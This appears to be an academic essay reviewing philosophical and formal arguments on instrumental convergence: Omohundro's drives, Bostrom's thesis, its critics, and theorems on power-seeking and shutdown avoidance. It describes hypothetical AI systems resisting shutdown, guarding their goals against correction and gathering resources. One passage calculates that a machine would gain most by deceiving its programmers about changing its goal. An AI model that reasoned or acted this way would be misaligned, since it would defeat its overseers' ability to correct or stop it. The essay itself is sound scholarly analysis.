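But the farmer would have stopped at one field if he had felt safe there. Hobbes thought nobody is safe without a government because people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. His remedy was an authority strong enough to protect everyone. A machine that people can switch off or retrain is similarly insecure, so it may have the farmer's reason to seek more power. A machine far stronger than all its rivals would have less to fear, but it would also have no authority above it.

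Reasoning about what everyone needs can also support cooperation and justice. Sharadin gives several examples from philosophy in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading, Kant argued that we all sometimes need help, whatever our aims, so we all have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls based principles of justice on "primary goods", which any rational person would want whatever else they wanted. So an agent that depends on others may have reason to cooperate with them as well as to protect itself against them.

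### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He started from microeconomics and argued that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently will tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself, keep its goal and behave like a rational economic agent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody has to program these tendencies in, because destroying or disabling a system stops its progress towards almost any objective. Omohundro warned that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

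The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off.

Arbital's *Instrumental Convergence* explains how we could predict an agent's means without knowing its ends. Suppose explorers on a distant planet find giant metal pipes and superconducting cables that carry electricity. They would guess that aliens built these for some purpose, even without knowing whether the aliens made cars or computers, because moving materials and energy efficiently is useful for making almost anything.

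Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes this kind of prediction about intelligent agents in general. He lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. One of his example agents is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

**Survival.** The machine can calculate more digits if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it doesn't value its own life. But Bostrom notes that software can copy itself or move to other hardware, so it may have no reason to protect any particular computer. Similarly, Russell's robot has little reason to resist being switched off if another robot will bring the coffee.

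**Stable goals.** If someone changes the machine's goal to counting sand, it will stop calculating digits, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

Greater intelligence can help an agent achieve its goals. A more intelligent machine might, for example, find a faster method of calculation. Bostrom doesn't think this gives every agent a reason to become as intelligent as possible, because thinking takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to know much itself. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less need for its brain and digests part of it.

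**Technology.** Faster chips would produce more digits from the same electricity. But whether a technology is an improvement depends on whose goals we consider. Mechanised looms made weaving more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reason to oppose them.

**Resources.** With more matter and energy, the machine could build more computers. Humans gather much of their wealth to impress other people, but Bostrom thinks a machine without that motive would still have reason to gather more than a modest amount. A machine that could build one self-reproducing space probe could collect resources from distant stars while using few of its own after the first launch. Even if its goals concerned only its home planet, it could use those resources to defend the planet and to plan better.

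Bostrom limits the claim about resources too. An agent that can't travel through space easily, or that lacks the technology to turn raw matter into something useful, may not find expansion worthwhile. It may also have nothing to colonise if rivals have already taken everything within reach. He also admits that we don't fully understand what an agent would have reason to do if other superintelligent agents might exist.

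If his argument is right, good behaviour is poor evidence of good intentions. The pi-calculating machine might treat people well for years because they supply its electricity. If it came to expect that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating at once, without any change in its goal.

### Why a useful thing may not be worth pursuing

The billionaire example showed that an agent may have no good reason to pursue something that would be useful to have. Gallow adds the case of a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If she stopped to improve her mind or develop advanced technology, you would wait longer for the milk.

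An example with invented numbers shows when Gallow's point applies. Suppose Sia takes 10 minutes to deliver a quart of milk on foot. She could instead spend three days (4,320 minutes) building a drone that delivers each quart in 2 minutes.

- One quart: 10 minutes on foot, 4,322 with the drone
- 1,000 quarts, one after another: 10,000 minutes on foot, 6,320 with the drone

A ready-made drone would help Sia in both cases, but building one is worth the time only if she has more than 540 deliveries to make. Power that takes time to acquire is therefore more worthwhile for agents with large, long-lasting goals than for agents with small, urgent ones. The digits of pi never run out, so the machine that calculates them is an especially favourable example for Bostrom.

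Defenders of the thesis can reply that the expected losses from seeking power shrink as an agent's ability grows. The woman who considered trying to become a billionaire decided against it because she had only a 1 per cent chance of success. If she had a 90 per cent chance and the same utilities (100 for success, 60 for her present life and 40 for failure), trying would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. That is more than the 60 she gets from her present life, so she should try.

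Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume that Sia's costs are low is to assume something about her desires. The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't infer those desires from her intelligence. He is right about some costs. If the woman disliked great wealth so much that life as a billionaire was worth only 50 to her, she should refuse even if she were certain to succeed. But greater ability can reduce an agent's risk of failure and the time it needs, whatever it wants. Greater ability can also make extra power less necessary, since a very able courier may deliver the milk promptly with what she already has.

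Arbital defends the thesis but warns that something being useful doesn't necessarily mean agents will pursue it. If you want to get to San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than staying at home, but if someone else sells a ticket for $400, buying that one is better still. To show that agents will pursue something, you have to show that it is part of the best available plan for most goals, not just that it is better than doing nothing.

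Arbital argues that gathering resources often passes this test. Suppose a superintelligent paperclip-maker with no opposition could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by absorbing all the matter it could reach. It might have a better plan that we haven't thought of, but it would choose that plan only if it expected even more paperclips. Trading with people and respecting their property would yield more paperclips than doing nothing, but presumably far fewer than absorbing all that matter, so we shouldn't expect the machine to do that. The argument is convincing for a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

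An agent may also have several final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that something can help with one of these goals but hinder them taken together. Suppose disabling the off switch would raise the coffee robot's chance of success from 0.9 to 1. If the robot values only the coffee, with a utility of 1, disabling the switch raises its expected utility by 0.1. If it also assigns a utility of 0.5 to its owner being able to stop it, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 1.4, while disabling it has only 1. Survival would still help the robot fetch coffee, but the robot wouldn't disable the switch to protect itself. To predict that a robot would disable the switch, we need to know what else it values and how much.

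### What it is to promote a goal

Sharadin questions the first half of Bostrom's inference, that acquiring resources would help almost any agent. He holds that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom seems to think that an act promotes a goal by making success more likely. But "more likely" requires a comparison, and each of the obvious alternatives to compare the act with fails in some cases. Sharadin illustrates this with Artie, an academic looking for a job.

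- Doing nothing: Artie will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing is obviously the way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
- Not doing the act: Artie will get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean. If he didn't write to the one, he would write to the other. Writing to the head of department guarantees success, yet it makes success no more likely than it would otherwise have been.
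- The chance of success just beforehand: Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He has a 95 per cent chance if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes occasionally and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. Because he will probably publish regularly, his overall chance is already about 91 per cent. Publishing occasionally would lower it to 75 per cent, so this test implies that publishing occasionally works against tenure, which is absurd.

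Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other particular act. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons then become comparative too. Sharadin imagines someone giving us the alarming warning that a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals. Brett has this reason only in comparison with cooking and eating poison, so we need to worry only if he is likely to face that choice.

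Sharadin finds the same weakness in the claim that superintelligent agents have a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. Acquiring extreme levels probably does promote almost any goal better than acquiring nothing, but few agents will have only those two options. He suggests that we could make that choice even rarer by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. He thinks the frightening version of the claim, that extreme levels are better than moderate ones for almost any goal, is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class has a reason not to become too rich.

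Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. He describes a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using extra resources to check the count, as long as checking has no downside. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure after one count, and a large bank of cameras would make it 99.99 per cent sure. If getting the cameras has no downside, a machine that maximises expected utility will get them. But if getting them carries even a 1-in-1,000 risk that alarmed humans will destroy the paperclips, its chance of success falls to 0.999 × 0.9999, or about 99.89 per cent, and it does better to stop after one count. So a modest goal can give a machine a reason to acquire unlimited resources, but a very weak reason that a small risk can outweigh.

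Sharadin's argument shows that whether extreme acquisition is rational depends on the agent's goal, not that it is rarely rational. For an agent calculating the digits of pi, more computers are nearly always better. A defender of the thesis therefore has to argue that advanced AI systems will have goals like this one. Sharadin sees no reason to expect that they will if the argument assumes nothing about an agent's goals, as it claims to. A defender could drop that claim and argue that companies will give AI systems open-ended objectives, such as making as much money as possible. This might well be true of some systems, but it is a prediction about companies and can't be derived from rationality.

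### Why an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom considers stable goals in some ways more fundamental than survival. If a machine whose final goal is to calculate pi leaves behind a copy with the same goal, the calculation continues, but it stops if the machine survives with a different goal. The argument applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent drops an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better method.

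The standard argument is that an agent judges a proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now. Häggström's paperclip-making machine, for example, judges whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips would result. People who could correct a machine's goals would then be a threat to it, so it would have a reason to seek the power to put itself out of their reach.

Gallow shows that keeping a goal can be a bad way to achieve it. In his example, Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing the right-hand one makes her want only to press the left. If she does what she wants each time, five presses will go left, right, left, right, left, so she will press the left button three times. If she protects her original goal by pressing only the right-hand button, she will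 still want to press the left one after five presses but will never have pressed it.

Few real situations resemble this one, but Bostrom lists more ordinary reasons why an agent might change its own final goals:

- It might want to make a particular impression on others who can see its goals. For example, it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it.
- Others may care about what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
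- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory and hardly ever affect a decision, so that deleting it saves more than it costs.

People also knowingly change their goals. Someone who is not especially fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

### Giving up a goal to win trust

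*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea that an agent might change its goals to influence others. In the paper's story, a machine that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably know this. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. It also makes its code easier to understand so they can check the change.

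Suppose the machine will make 1,000 paperclips if it survives with its old goal and 500 with the new one. The programmers will leave it running with a probability of 95 per cent if they trust it and 20 per cent if they don't. Its expected number of paperclips is then:

- Keeping its goal openly: 0.2 × 1,000 = 200
- Changing its goal where the programmers can see: 0.95 × 500 = 475
- Changing its goal where they can't see: 0.2 × 500 = 100
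- Keeping its goal and fooling them: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

The machine would serve its old goal by changing to a new one if the programmers can verify the change, but it would serve the old goal even better by deceiving them. Miller and colleagues likewise hold that an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its current goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. An agent that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would probably keep its goal.

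These exceptions are therefore consistent with the standard argument's assumption that an agent judges changes by its current goal, but they make its conclusion less bleak. Once the machine has really changed, it will still care about people even when it becomes strong enough to ignore them. In the story, it spends resources searching for hidden code that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal. But an agent could also change for the worse to influence others. Omohundro suggested that a machine might add a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, so that potential attackers would take its threats seriously.

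### The timing problem

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the standard argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that an agent would be instrumentally irrational to give the goal up.

Southan and his co-authors give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She did not fail to take a means to her goal on either day, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday. They conclude that instrumental rationality never required her to keep the goal.

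This resembles the case of Jo, who could become consistent by giving up the murder instead of picking up the cleaver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a common view, the "wide-scope" interpretation, on which an agent who intends an end but not the necessary means can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. The entry reports the objection that these three responses are not equally rational, since giving up a belief just to escape the conflict seems worse than the other two.

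The paper calls the most obvious reply to its argument the "delay objection". In a critic's example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic says Marian is irrational on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but neglects something she knows is necessary for getting one.

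Southan and his co-authors agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to get rid of the means she will need tomorrow, for instance by throwing away her brushes, because she would then fail at something she was still trying to do. They make an exception when what she gives up is the goal itself, since she then never fails at anything she wants at the time.

The critic answers that people are irrational when they neglect the necessary means to their goals, whether or not they later fail, and this seems right. If Marian threw away her brushes and a neighbour happened to leave her a new set, she would get her blue wall, but she would still have acted irrationally. Since she can be irrational without failing at a goal she still has, avoiding that failure by letting the goal lapse doesn't obviously excuse her.

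Other critics suspect that the two sides mean different things by "goal". Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or switch after the first day to wanting cakes and baking 10 a day. If it judges the future by the goal it has now, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, keeping and switching both score 100, and switching would score 190 if it could bake 20 cakes a day. One critic observes that a machine that judged in this second way would want to give itself very easy goals immediately.

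Southan replies that the paper doesn't assume either kind of machine and doesn't predict that agents will change their goals. He defines a final goal as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and says that having one isn't in itself a reason to keep it. A critic finds this hard to understand, because someone who tells his boss that he has the goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't seem to have much of a goal. The critic thinks that whatever makes a system work towards a result will also make it avoid decisions that would prevent that result.

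The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what machines will do. Both think that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and Gallow's formal results also favour keeping one's desires. One critic expects developers to build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it depends on how people build AI, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligence.

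A machine indifferent to changes in its goals would have less reason to resist engineers who wanted to correct it. But while it kept its present goal, it could still have reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off.

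## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Whether an agent has a reason to gather resources or resist shutdown depends on what it wants, and nobody knows what future machines will want. Several researchers have tried to work out how common such reasons would be by treating an agent's goals as randomly drawn. Their theorems seem to conflict. One implies that most agents would avoid shutdown, and another implies that an agent choosing between any two acts is equally likely to prefer either. Both proofs are sound, so the conflict must come from their assumptions.

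### Goals drawn at random

Suppose a machine's actions can lead to three outcomes, A, B and C. It might value A at 10, B at 4 and C at 0. If we know nothing about what it wants, we should think it equally likely to assign those three numbers in any other order. There are six orders, or permutations, and A comes top in two of them, so the chance that the machine likes A best is one in three.

Tarsney builds his model of ignorance on this idea and adds two conditions. We can't rule out any pattern of utilities in advance, and the machine must prefer some outcomes to others, since otherwise it would have no goals. Gallow makes somewhat different assumptions: we expect the same utility from every outcome, and we think each outcome's utility is as likely to be above that expected value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Gallow also assumes that learning the utilities of some outcomes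 tells us nothing about the utilities of the others.

Both models leave out similarities between outcomes. If we learned that a machine loves having 1,000 paperclips, we would normally expect it to like having 1,001. In Gallow's model, we would learn nothing about how much it likes having 1,001, and in Tarsney's we would learn no more about that than about how much it likes an empty universe. This is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but it causes problems when people apply the theorems to real machines.

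### Counting the ways to assign rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the theorem that most later work builds on. It models the world as a finite set of states. At each step, the agent receives the reward for its current state and chooses an action that takes it to another state or keeps it where it is. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. An optimal agent follows the plan with the highest total discounted reward.

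They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take many possible reward functions, work out the best total the agent could get from that state under each, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can achieve from state *s*, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s*. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like a reward per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

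Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

To see why an agent would tend to keep its options open, suppose a machine can either shut down for good or carry on and settle permanently in a mine, a workshop or a library. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the state it ends up in matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four end states in 24 ways. Each state gets the 4 in six of them, so shutting down is optimal in six cases and carrying on is optimal in the other 18.

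Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes shutdown the best end state, swapping shutdown's reward with the mine's makes carrying on optimal. Different starting assignments lead to different results, so carrying on is optimal in at least as many assignments as shutdown is. In the example, shutdown's reward can also be swapped with the workshop's or the library's, so carrying on is optimal in three times as many assignments as shutdown. With 999 other end states, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

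The argument doesn't depend on which rewards we start with. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game by killing the player. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most ways of rewarding the game's states look nothing like its usual score, but most of them make it optimal to avoid dying immediately.

By the same count, 18 of the 24 assignments keep the machine out of the library. Turner and colleagues accept this consequence, and note that their agents also tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. Shutdown differs from these places because the agent can't leave it, whereas a robot can cross the centre of a room on its way to something better. The argument also requires a patient agent, because the number of later options doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the very next reward.

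More power in this sense doesn't always make an option better, so the result isn't true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, a position with a power of 3/4 leaves three end states within reach, while a position with a power of 2/3 leaves only two of them. Going to the more powerful position is optimal only one time in three, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two end states that both positions can reach.

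The definition also assumes that the agent knows the best plan for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that any reader could follow some plan that picks a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that readers have the power to win. They offer a variant that counts only the plans an agent knows about. They also caution that their theorems cover only finite worlds in which the agent can observe everything, and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

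Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They found it is enough for a decision procedure to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one choice to another. Suppose the machine at the fork goes to its favourite end state 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Averaged over the 24 assignments, it still shuts down only a quarter of the time.

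### Goals that training leaves open

Developers don't choose rewards at random, and a trained agent may not end up pursuing what they rewarded. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore starts from the goals that training doesn't rule out. This "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

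They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end lead to the same behaviour as long as the coin is there. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation where it can choose to shut down. If we swap the rewards of two states it never visited in training, its training behaviour is still optimal, so the altered goal also belongs to the set. Krakovna and Kramar can then reuse the swapping argument. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. That is three-quarters when *n* is 3 and nine-tenths when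 *n* is 9.

The number *n* depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent values each step 90 per cent as much as the one before. A state that it can enter at once and stay in is then worth 10 visits (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), but a state that takes 31 steps to reach is worth only 0.9³⁰ × 10, or about 0.42 visits. The swap works only for states worth more than the single visit the agent gets from shutdown, so the distant state doesn't count toward *n*. If the agent values each step 99 per cent as much, the distant state is worth about 74 visits and counts toward *n*.

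Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions. The number of states is finite, the agent is patient, and it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Rewards are never negative, which matters because an agent that loses a point for every step it stays on could have a good reason to shut down. They also assume that training gives the agent a goal and that this goal is chosen at random from the compatible set.

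### Dreamland and the old lady

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. In his later paper, he focuses on the theorem by Turner and colleagues. He points out that by "power" they mean only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever these are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. So the theorem doesn't establish what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

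He also questions whether we can predict what an agent will do by counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that are each a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. If the machine at the fork can choose among 97 dream states, the mine, the workshop and the library, the best end state is in Dreamland for 97 per cent of the ways of assigning rewards. The reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive now implies that nearly every agent should go to Dreamland and stay there.

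Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to remedy. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it abandons the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

The reply is right, but it leaves defenders with a weaker argument that still has some value. They can measure an option by how many outcomes it makes possible that differ in ways the agent might care about. Counting one sheep is much like counting another, whereas a mine and a library would serve very different goals. But deciding which differences count requires an assumption about the agent's goals. For example, if we describe the fork with only two end states, "on" and "off", half of the assignments favour shutdown.

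Thorstad's other objection is that permuting an agent's values doesn't show how it will behave. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with the value of some other state would produce an agent that stays on, but the original agent still acts on its own values. The permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have had them.

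He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street (which he values at 1), robbing her (−100), blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500). Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the acts, 18 make a crime the best choice, the same proportion as in the example with the mine. But he helps her because of values that come from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not by mere luck. Adding more possible crimes to the list would hardly change how likely he is to commit one.

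This is a good reason not to read the fraction of permutations as a probability, but a less convincing reason to expect agents to accept shutdown. Thorstad suggests that even an imperfectly trained superintelligent agent would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could reach that conclusion and still not care, like the amoralist professor.

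### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow considers what Sia, the agent in his milk example, would choose in any one-off decision if her desires were drawn at random. He proves that for any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one to the other. For example, one act could be calculating digits of pi and the other stopping to turn humanity into raw material.

The proof relies on symmetry. For any desires that make A better than B, we can reflect the value of every outcome about the average, so that an outcome 5 above it becomes 5 below. The reflected desires make B better than A by the same margin. Since they are as probable as the originals, A and B are equally likely to be the better act.

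When there are more than two acts, they need not be equally likely to rank highest, but Gallow proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance. That is 1/4 for three acts, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten. An act has an even chance of ranking above any given alternative, so if these comparisons were independent, its chance of ranking above all of them would be 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. But an act that ranks above one alternative is more likely to be a good one, and so to rank above the others, which can only raise its chance of ranking highest.

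This lower limit depends on what Gallow calls a "grand world" decision, in which the description of an outcome includes the act that led to it. Suppose that for each possible outcome, Sia has an act that is certain to bring it about, and that she also has an act that might bring about any of them. If she cares only about the outcome, the uncertain act can never be better than all the others, because she can choose the act that leads to her favourite outcome. But if she enjoys not knowing what will happen, the uncertain act might be the best. Gallow thinks real decisions are grand world decisions, since a real agent may care about what it does.

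An agent with randomly drawn desires is still more likely to choose some kinds of act, including those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with a certain result is a single random draw, but the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two draws, and averages vary less. If desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. The relative spread is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for an even gamble among four. The best of several acts usually has an unusually high expected utility, so an act whose expected utility varies more is more often the best, and also more often the worst.

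The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts have chances of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. It also isn't clear that the effect favours power, because Sia can't easily foresee what she would do after improving her own mind, and a plan to eliminate humanity could depend on how people responded.

Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will choose the first prize. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two possible results, while changing them leads to only one. When all three results are equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three. Gallow thinks this reasoning should apply to many other decisions, though not all.

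### Taking a prize, waiting, and playing with a gun

The tendency most relevant to power is to favour acts that allow more choices later. Gallow illustrates it with a game called Take or Wait. Each day Sia can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes and the game ends with the last. Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize to the fourth as the fourth to the first, but waiting keeps nine prizes available. She therefore takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all nine others, and the chance of that is one in ten.

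Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle such a series of choices. A resolute agent adopts a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. If Sia is resolute, she has ten plans to choose from, and only one of them takes the first prize. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and takes that into account now, so a sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the rest. She waits nine times in ten under both approaches.

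The fork with the mine has the same structure. Shutdown closes off the mine, the workshop and the library, just as taking the first prize closes off the other nine. To this extent, Gallow's results support those of Turner and colleagues. But he denies that a preference for more choices is a preference for survival, and he uses Russian roulette to explain why.

At each stage, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps her alive, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose the game allows at most nine rounds. She then has ten plans, one for each number of rounds from none to nine. Only one plan avoids the risk altogether, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she has a nine-in-ten chance of playing at least one round. A plan to play all nine gives her only a 19 per cent chance of survival.

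This result depends on Sia caring about the game itself. The prediction reverses if she cares only about what comes afterwards. Suppose survival would let her choose among nine futures, and death is a tenth outcome. The safe option lets her choose any of the nine, so playing is better only if she ranks death above all of them. The chance of that is one in ten, so she takes the safe option nine times in ten.

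### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. At each point, every strategy the agent could follow gives it a lottery over the possible outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful when the set of lotteries available to it is larger. There are several ways to define "larger", and they lead to different results.

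Under his Proposition 1, if one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a randomly drawn agent is more likely than not to choose the option with more lotteries. Suppose one vending machine sells tea and coffee, and another sells tea, coffee and juice. There is a one in three chance that the agent likes juice best, in which case it goes to the second machine. Otherwise it can get its favourite from either machine and, on Tarsney's assumption, picks one at random. Its overall chance of choosing the second machine is therefore two in three.

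Proposition 2 concerns an option that extends the available lotteries in every direction. Suppose a machine can give any one of three outcomes a 60 per cent chance, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. More computers would let it raise that chance to 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the computers raise its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.85. The machine would gain something whatever its preferences, unless it was indifferent among all three outcomes. Tarsney proves that a randomly drawn agent takes such an option with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of an outcome it disliked to get it.

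He thinks these results lend some support to more familiar claims. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it had survived, it could usually have got the same one by doing nothing. Free information doesn't shrink the set of available lotteries, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computers may help with almost any goal. But he grants that the argument is heavily idealised. Most real choices close off some possibilities as they open others, so these comparisons will rarely if ever apply exactly.

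Tarsney also tries a looser comparison, close to the one Turner and colleagues use, in which an option is more powerful if it contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and at least one more lottery. A randomly drawn agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other, but not necessarily more likely. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A, 1/2 of B and 1/6 of C, and one with a 1/6 chance of A, 2/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down offers more lotteries, but an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, so a randomly drawn agent is equally likely to go either way.

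Proposition 5 shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and always predict which one a randomly drawn agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney's proof compares two kinds of control over three outcomes. The first lets the agent remove an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets the agent raise the probability of an outcome of its choice to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

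| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard-to-please agent: 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent chooses to remove the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent chooses to boost the one it wants. If we are ignorant in Tarsney's sense, we don't know which kind of agent is more common, so we can't say which kind of control a randomly drawn agent is more likely to choose.

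Agents between these extremes also differ in which option they prefer. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *x*, removing an outcome is worth (1 + *x*)/2 and boosting one is worth 3/5 + *x*/5, so removal is better whenever *x* is above 1/3. If each utility were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents would choose removal. But that distribution is a further assumption about the agent's goals, and not knowing the goals doesn't justify it.

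### Caring about the act itself

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that agents maximise expected utility, and both find that randomly drawn agents tend to keep their options open. Neither thinks this is enough to show that AI would be catastrophic.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree most about cases like the extra computers. Every agent in Tarsney's model takes them. Gallow would count getting A with the computers and getting A without them as different outcomes, and would treat the agent's desire for one as independent of its desire for the other. On his assumptions, if desires follow a bell curve, the agent is only somewhat more likely than not to take the computers, because they leave less to chance.

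Tarsney's and Gallow's models are both extreme. An agent in Tarsney's model gives no weight to how it achieves something. In Gallow's model, how an agent achieves a result can matter to it as much as the result, so a machine might value proving a theorem on its own computers but strongly dislike proving the same theorem on rented ones. Most of the goals people give machines fall somewhere in between. Gallow defends his choice with the example of a machine calculating pi, which might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to disempower humanity. But a machine that wants only digits could have the same preference, because losing time means calculating fewer digits, so the example doesn't require the machine to care about the act itself.

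Tarsney also considers agents that have attitudes to their own acts. Such an agent could have an aversion to seeking power strong enough to outweigh any benefit, so no option would be certain to attract every agent. He thinks his weaker results might still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it.

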